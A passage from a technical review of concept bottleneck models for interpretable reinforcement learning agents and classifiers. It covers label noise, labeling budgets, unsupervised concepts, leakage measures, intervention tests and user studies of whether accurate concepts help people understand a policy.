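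In another test, Penaloza and colleagues used the confidence ratings that come with the bird labels. They flipped 10% of the labels that annotators were surest of and up to 40% of those they were least sure of. CPO raised species accuracy from 0.733 to 0.793 and concept AUC from 0.876 to 0.913.

All of these tests were supervised image classification, and the tests with noise trained the predictor jointly with the rest of the network. LICORICE trains its predictor separately, as in sequential training. In the one sequential comparison on birds, which had no added noise, CPO raised species accuracy only from 0.730 to 0.741 and concept AUC from 0.928 to 0.931. It is unknown how much CPO would help a LICORICE agent with a careless annotator.

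CPO can also use an earlier predictor as a reference, which limits how far new labels can move the current one. Penaloza and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the bird data, then gave it only concept labels for the rest. Without a reference, CPO did worse with labels for all the concepts than with labels for half, but it benefited from the full set when the earlier model was the reference. LICORICE could use the previous round's predictor in the same way, although if that predictor had learned systematic mistakes, using it as a reference would help preserve them.

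### Combining a few human labels with a vision model

*Concepts Worth Having* handles unreliable machine labels differently. Its model uses a vision-language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image, but not its answers about concepts. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings, so a human label for one image is evidence about others with similar embeddings.

A Gaussian process for each concept spreads the human labels through this space. The influence of one image's label on another image depends on the distance *d* between their embeddings, in proportion to

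exp(−*d*² ÷ 2ρ²),

where ρ is a length that the model learns. At *d* = ρ the factor is 0.61, and at *d* = 3ρ it is 0.01. A final linear layer then predicts the answer from the concepts.

The researchers compared this mixture with models that used only machine supervision and with an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the same number of human-labelled images. The table shows concept F1 scores. The human labels covered the equivalent of 340 images, between 0.7% and 7% of each training set.

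| Images | Machine only (best of three) | 340 human labels only | Human labels and CLIP embeddings | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 3D shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The mixture beat both cheaper options on every dataset. Embeddings from DINO, a vision model with no language component, worked about as well overall, so the gain seems to come from good image representations and doesn't require a model that can name concepts.

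The machine-only models again show that a model can score well on its task even when its concepts are poor. On faces, one of them scored 0.99 at predicting gender but only 0.58 on concepts.

This method has also been tested only on supervised tasks. Game frames could be harder, because two DoorKey images, one with the door open and one with it closed, differ in a single square. If a general-purpose vision model gives them nearly the same embedding, say with *d* = 0.1ρ, the factor is 0.995 and the label for one image will almost determine the prediction for the other. Embeddings from an agent trained on the game might separate them better.

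### Dividing a budget between people and machines

The number of machine labels that one correct label is worth depends partly on *w*, the exchange rate between reward and concept error. In DoorKey, 100 correct labels gave a reward of 0.77 and a concept error of 0.26, while 300 labels from GPT-4o gave 0.83 and 0.31. The scores tie at *w* = 0.06 ÷ 0.05 = 1.2, though with five runs each, the tie could easily be at a different value. Below the tie, the machine labels are better, provided 300 of them cost no more than 100 correct ones. In DynamicObstacles, 100 correct labels were better on both measures than 300 from GPT-4o.

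A designer can also split the labeling of each state between a person and a machine, since the machine may label some concepts accurately and others poorly. Suppose, as before, that a person needs 4 seconds to take in a DoorKey image and half a second to enter each value. The budget equals 3,000 seconds of the person's time, and each machine label for a full state uses the equivalent of half a second. The machine gets ten of the concepts wrong 1% of the time, but it gets the agent's direction and the door's state wrong 40% of the time.

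| Plan | Cost per state | States labelled | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person labels all twelve concepts | 10 seconds | 300 | 0 |
| Machine labels all twelve | 0.5 seconds | 6,000 | 0.075 |
| Machine labels ten, person labels two | 5.5 seconds | 545 | 0.008 |

The third plan covers about 80% more states than the person could alone, with a label error below 1%. The second plan may still be better if the machine's mistakes are random, because 6,000 labels would average most of them out. If the mistakes are systematic, the predictor will learn them, and its concept error is unlikely to fall much below 0.075.

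The designer first has to find out which concepts the machine gets wrong. If both annotators labelled 50 states in full, they would use 525 seconds of the budget and leave enough for 450 more states under the third plan, or 500 in total. Among 50 states, an error rate of 40% produces about 20 mistakes and a rate of 1% usually produces none or one, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. The person's corrections also show whether the mistakes follow a pattern, such as the machine always missing open doors.

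In a method like LICORICE, the designer should repeat this check every round. An untrained DoorKey agent rarely opens the door, so a machine that labels every door as closed would look almost perfect in the first round. Ye and colleagues suggest that future work divide the labeling more flexibly, with a separate classifier that sends a request to a person when the machine is likely to be wrong.

### Agents that find their own concepts

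Another way to avoid wrong labels is to use none and let the agent form its own concepts. In Prism, Pravetz first trains an ordinary agent and freezes the part of its network that turns an observation into 128 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts these lists of numbers into 64 groups. A new policy receives only the current state's group number, so each state has exactly one concept, such as "group 16", instead of a list of twelve values.

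On a small 7×7 Go board, a PPO agent restricted in this way won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted agent. Some groups affected the win rate far more than others. When Pravetz replaced the agent's moves in group 16, which covered only 15.4% of states, with random legal ones, its win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same in the most common group, which covered 33% of states, reduced the win rate only to 90.6%.

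The Go result is weaker evidence for the concepts than it seems, because an agent can win almost every game against GnuGo on this board without informative concepts. Another of Pravetz's agents put every position into a single group, so its policy received no information about the board, and it still won 98% of its games.

In the Atari game Breakout, the same method reduced the PPO agent's reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. Pravetz attributes this to the groups, which put similar-looking frames together even when the ball is moving in different directions and the paddle should move in opposite ones.

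Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, apply unlabelled concepts to teams of agents that each see only part of the game. Each agent summarises what it has seen and done in 16 slots. A slot holds one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and the network blends them according to a probability *p*:

slot value = *p* × present vector + (1 − *p*) × absent vector.

The agent estimates the value of each action from a weighted sum of its slots. Three extra losses shape the slots in place of concept labels. One trains them to reconstruct the agent's observation, another trains the whole team's slots to reconstruct the full state of the game, and the third trains a network to predict the next slot values. Agents also earn a bonus for reaching situations where this prediction is poor, which encourages them to explore.

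Sun and colleagues tested the method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and on a food-gathering task. It matched or beat the alternatives, with its clearest lead on the hardest battles. In one of these, where eight units face nine, it won more than 90% of the time. Without the exploration bonus, the agents got stuck in poor strategies there, so the concept slots alone don't explain the high win rate.

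### No error without a name

Like the patterns that factorisation finds in a trained network, these groups and slots have no concept error until someone decides what each one means, because "Group 16", for example, can't otherwise be right or wrong about a board.

Sun and colleagues named their slots after training. They measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each observed feature, then matched every feature to a different slot. In a battle of three units against five, this named 11 of the 16 slots, with names such as "enemy unit 1 tracking" and "self-state". The matching gives every feature a slot even if that slot affects it only weakly, so having a name is not evidence that the name fits.

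They also fixed one slot at a time to "absent" and played ten games for each. The unmodified team won every game. The win rate fell to 0 when they fixed the slot for the agent's own state, and to 0.9 when they fixed one of the slots about a teammate. The second result is a single loss and could be chance. The first shows that the team relies on that slot, but not that the slot's name is correct.

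A slot's concept error depends on which concept the slot is said to represent. Over one game, the activation of the slot for enemy unit 1 fell as the enemy moved away, rose when it came back and dropped sharply when it died. While the enemy was far away, the slot was wrong if it stands for "enemy 1 is alive" but right if it stands for "enemy 1 is close". Someone therefore has to choose the definition before measuring the error.

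Naming Prism's 64 groups also takes work. A person who looked at 20 boards from each group would study 1,280 boards, which would take about three and a half hours at ten seconds each, compared with 50 minutes to label 300 states in DoorKey. Clustering again with a different random seed gives noticeably different groups, so the names wouldn't carry over. If only half of the boards in a group share the property that seemed to define it, the person can reject the name but can't correct the group without retraining the policy that depends on it.

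## Whether lower concept error makes a policy easier to understand

Anyone who has the true values can check a named concept, and it is natural to take a low concept error as a sign that people can understand the agent. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If concept error is low, each value in the bottleneck means what its name says.
2. The agent's action depends only on those values.
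3. So a person who reads the values understands why the agent acted as it did.

Premise 2 is true by construction for a policy of the form *f*(*g*(*s*)) and false for a policy with a residual channel. Premise 1 and the step to the conclusion are less certain.

### Correct values that carry extra information

Suppose a designer adds a moving obstacle to the second room of DoorKey but leaves the list of concepts unchanged. When the agent stands in front of the open door, the predictor gives "door open" a probability of 0.9 if the way ahead is clear and 0.7 if the obstacle is about to cross the agent's path. The action head has learned to move forward at 0.9 and wait at 0.7.

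Both probabilities round to "open", so the predictor is right both times and its concept error is 0. The cross-entropy is a little higher at 0.7 (0.36 instead of 0.11), but avoiding a collision outweighs that increase. A person reading the concepts sees the same twelve correct values in both states but two different actions. If that person confirms that the door is open by setting the value to 1, the agent may walk into the obstacle.

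The extra signal is an example of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) separates two kinds. In task leakage, a predicted concept value reveals more about the right answer than the true value does, as in the obstacle example. In inter-concept leakage, the predicted value of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value does.

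This kind of leakage requires concept values that can vary without changing the label a reader sees, and it grows when training rewards that variation. Joint training on probabilities or raw scores meets both conditions, because the reward gradient can lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.7 whenever that helps the agent. LICORICE, by Ye and colleagues, limits both. For discrete concepts, it passes only the most probable class to the action head, which therefore receives "open" whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9. Its concept predictor is also frozen, so it can't learn from reward to encode extra information.

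Some leakage is still possible. The concepts in PixelCartPole are continuous, and the action head receives them as real numbers, whose small errors may reflect something else in the image. A wrong hard class can also carry information, like the false key row in the earlier example, but it raises concept error, so this leakage would at least show up in the usual measure.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced a score for each kind of leakage. In the version that Moreau and colleagues use, the task leakage of concept *i* is

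max(0, [I(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − I(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] ÷ H(*y*)).

Here *ĉ*ᵢ is the predicted value, *c*ᵢ is the true one and *y* is the right answer, which for an agent could be the best action. The mutual information I is the average number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and H(*y*) is the entropy of the answer.

In the obstacle example, suppose the door is closed in half of the states where the agent faces it, and the best action there is to toggle. The door is open in the other half, with the way clear in a quarter of all these states and the obstacle coming in the remaining quarter. The entropy of the best action is 1.5 bits. Knowing the true state of the door removes 1 bit of this uncertainty, and knowing the leaky probability removes all 1.5. The score is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, with a concept error of 0.

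Low concept error is still some evidence of low leakage. Moreau and colleagues found significantly less task leakage in concepts that a jointly trained news article classifier predicted with average or high accuracy than in those it predicted poorly. Concepts with more task leakage also tended to have more inter-concept leakage.

Two models can have the same concept accuracy but differ greatly in how much they rely on information outside the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared two bird classifiers with the same 22 named concepts, the second of which also had 500 unnamed units in its bottleneck. Their concept scores were almost identical, with an area under the curve of 93.9% for the first and 93.7% for the second. However, the first identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, and the second 73.3%. Nobody could tell from the concept scores alone which model relied heavily on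 information outside the named concepts.

According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues found that the causes of leakage include too little concept supervision and an incomplete list of concepts. An agent with 300 labelled states has little supervision, and its list of concepts is often incomplete too. None of the reinforcement learning studies discussed so far appears to report a leakage score.

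### Whether leakage matters

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always harmful. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain the right answer either, and it is less accurate. The better test, on this view, is whether the answer improves when someone corrects the concepts. Several leaky models, including the bird classifier with 500 unnamed units, failed this test at first but passed once their training included a loss for mistakes made after full correction. For a typical species, the bird classifier shared 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the model without leakage. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random seeds, shared 4.5.

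A model that passes the test with every concept corrected may still do badly when only a few are corrected. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers with the same kind of loss and 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the prediction was at some point worse than before any correction. Their penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually slight, so the percentages overstate the problem. All of these tests measure whether corrections help, and an agent could pass them while its reader still doesn't understand why it sometimes waits at an open door.

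Concept error also doesn't measure whether the labels mean anything. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, and accuracy on 100 categories still exceeded 85%. The target values for such concepts come from a vision-language model, which returns a similarity score for any string. A predictor could therefore match these targets closely and have a low measured error even though the concepts mean nothing to a person. Tapli and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to both parts of the network being linear. Together, the two parts form a single linear map from image features to the answer, so the concepts in between make no difference. They fix this with a nonlinear layer in the predictor.

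### From reading the values to understanding the action

Even if every concept value is right and nothing leaks, a person who reads the values sees only the inputs to the action head, *f*. In LICORICE, *f* is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. The twelve DoorKey concepts allow 2.88 million combinations of values, though many can't occur in the game, and nobody can work out from the weights what *f* does with each combination.

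The first DoorKey example was easy to follow because the reader already knows how to play. The reader, not the concept values, supplied the rule that an agent facing right should turn left when it needs a key above it. The concept values fit that rule, but they would fit just as well if the agent had turned left for some other reason.

Some concepts also mean little to a person even when the policy predicts them accurately. The Pong list includes the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which has 704 possible values. People can define and check jerk, but few could say what a given value implies for the next move.

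A predictor can have a low average error and still be wrong about a concept whenever that concept affects the best action. Suppose a DoorKey episode lasts 50 steps and the state of the door affects the best action in two of them. A predictor that is wrong about the door in only those two steps, and right about everything else, has an error of 0.04 on that concept and about 0.003 averaged over all twelve concepts.

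In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) trained two concept bottleneck models to recommend Blackjack moves from pictures of the cards. The concepts described the player's total, whether the player held an ace worth 11, and what the dealer was showing. One model had trained on a deck whose aces and sevens looked different from those in the test deck, so it misread those cards in the test.

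| Model | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of recommended moves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test deck | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Trained on different aces and sevens | 96.4% | 81.3% |

A drop of 3.4 percentage points in concept accuracy accompanied a drop of 17.6 points in recommendation quality. Average concept accuracy probably understates the harm because the concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as "is the dealer's card worth 10?", and the answer to most of them is no in any given hand. A model that mistakes one total for another gets only two of these answers wrong but can still recommend the wrong move.

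### LICORICE's intervention test

Ye and colleagues tested whether correcting concepts helps their trained agents. The procedure was automatic:

1. Add noise to the predicted concepts. In PixelCartPole, this was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In three games with discrete concepts, each value changed at random with a probability of 0.2.
2. Correct each concept on its own and record how much the reward rises.
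3. Rank the concepts by that rise.
4. Correct them cumulatively in that order, starting with the most helpful.

The noise cut the reward sharply, and the reward recovered as the program corrected more concepts. This is evidence that the action head responds properly to true concept values. If the head had relied on other information encoded in the predicted values, it could have done worse with true values than with predicted ones, as the X-ray model of Koh and colleagues did at a low λ.

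The test doesn't show that a person could make the corrections, because the program had access to every true value and to which concepts would help most. With this much noise, a DoorKey state has on average about 2.4 wrong values out of twelve, and 93% of states have at least one. Someone correcting all of them over a 50-step episode would have to notice and change about 120 values.

The errors were also artificial, consisting of independent random noise. A trained predictor's mistakes are often consistent, and the action head may have learned to allow for them, so correcting them could help less or even do harm. In PixelCartPole, a typical error of about 0.2 is small for the cart's position, which runs from −2.4 to 2.4, but nearly as large as the greatest possible tilt of the pole, whose angle runs from −0.21 to 0.21 radians. A ranking of concepts from this test therefore partly reflects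 the size of the noise relative to each concept's range.

### A shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues provide the best example of a bottleneck helping people understand an agent. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose actions in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed. The third picks the action. The researchers train it as a small neural network, then convert it into a decision tree so that a person can follow the comparisons behind each move.

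In Pong, the tree showed that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on screen, while the opponent doesn't.

To confirm the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game, which had evidently learned a similar shortcut. Nobody had suspected this because maps of which parts of the image influenced those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

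The correction was simple. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. (The Pong list in LICORICE has no entry for the opponent, so it offers no such shortcut.)

Concept error played no part in the discovery. The object positions came from the game's memory and were almost perfect, and the opponent's position was accurate all along. The fault was in how the agent used the opponent's position, and it was found because the last stage, *f*, was readable. If *f* had been opaque, a person would have seen correct positions for the ball and both paddles and probably assumed that the agent was watching the ball.

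A readable last stage has drawbacks. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the precomputed relations, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural networks did noticeably worse in one. Unlike a network, which can work out a distance from two positions, a tree has to be given the distance. The Pong case is a single finding by the people who built the system. They simulated the expert guidance and ran no user study, so it remains unclear whether other people would have spotted the problem.

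### Studies with people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with people, though it concerns classification rather than agents. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people identified which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The email concepts were somewhat subjective, such as "time pressure", while the bird concepts were visible features, such as a striped chest. Each model used six concepts.

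Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four levels of support. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of them. The table gives the share of items people classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

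In the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but adding concepts to the model's answer made no significant difference overall. Concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. In the sparrow task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer.

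About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in the interactive sparrow group to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

The sparrow study also gives some idea of how well people find wrong concepts, which LICORICE's test did not settle. Participants changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. If those who never changed anything saw a proportionate share of the errors, the others changed about half of the wrong values. These results came from a task with six clearly visible features and no time limit. With emails, people changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and their accuracy didn't improve.

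These studies don't show whether lower concept error would have helped, because Bogani and colleagues did not systematically vary it. Furby and colleagues came closer by testing their two Blackjack models on 104 people. Their task is also more like reinforcement learning than bird identification is, because the model recommends actions in a game, though it learned them from a strategy guide instead of from reward.

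With the more accurate model, players who saw its concepts made the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its recommendation, a gain of 6.4 points. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%, a gain of 3.3 points. The difference between these gains has a standard error of about 5 points, so we can't tell from this study whether concepts help more when they are more accurate. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

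Furby and colleagues also asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images with a model's help. The model was right on 70% of them. The participants agreed with its first diagnosis on 82% of the images where they changed no concepts and 66% of those where they changed some. Furby and colleagues conclude that people who don't intervene trust the model too much. But the participants may have changed concepts mainly on images where they already disagreed with the model. Ye and colleagues similarly warn that an agent's apparent transparency could lead people to trust its flawed decisions.

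### Reinforcement learning agents

Existing user studies of reinforcement learning agents test other kinds of explanation. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had 75 people learn Connect 4 with help from a game-playing agent. Those who received concept-based explanations of its moves improved their own play. Bogani and colleagues note that the study had only 15 people per condition and measured how well the explanations worked as training. The agent also had no bottleneck, so its moves didn't depend strictly on the concepts in the explanation.

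Other researchers have asked people to diagnose an agent directly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried, with or without an explanation, to identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused an unexpected action. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 people looked for the event that triggered a change in a faulty agent's behaviour. Neither study used concept bottlenecks.

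No published study appears to test whether people understand a concept bottleneck policy better when its concept error is lower. Such a study could use LICORICE's single-round and full versions, which earn the same reward in DoorKey but differ in concept error. Researchers could show people the concepts from one version or the other and ask them to predict the next action, or to say which concept value caused a mistake. Because the two versions earn the same reward, a difference in people's answers would be hard to attribute to one agent playing better.

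### Concept error as a first check

Moreau and colleagues treat accurate concepts and low leakage as separate conditions, both of which a model must meet for its explanations to be faithful. On this view, low concept error is necessary but was never meant to prove that people understand the policy. The DoorKey agent trained on GPT-4o's labels shows why accuracy matters, since no reader could make sense of its moves from a list of concepts with almost a third of the values wrong.

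Concept error is also quick to measure. A person can label 60 DoorKey states in about ten minutes. The study of 70 people took a median of 21 minutes per person, or about 25 hours of participants' time for a single comparison. It makes sense to discard agents with badly wrong concepts before running such a study.

How much low concept error matters for understanding a policy depends on how the error is measured. A Pong predictor that always places the ball three pixels too low is wrong every time under exact matching, yet a person could easily follow the game from its output. The DoorKey predictor that fails only at the door has a low average error but would mislead a reader at the one moment that matters. A better check would measure error in the states where a concept affects the action. A program can find these states without labels by changing each predicted value one at a time and recording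 whether *f* then outputs a different action. The ten minutes of labelling could go to those states.
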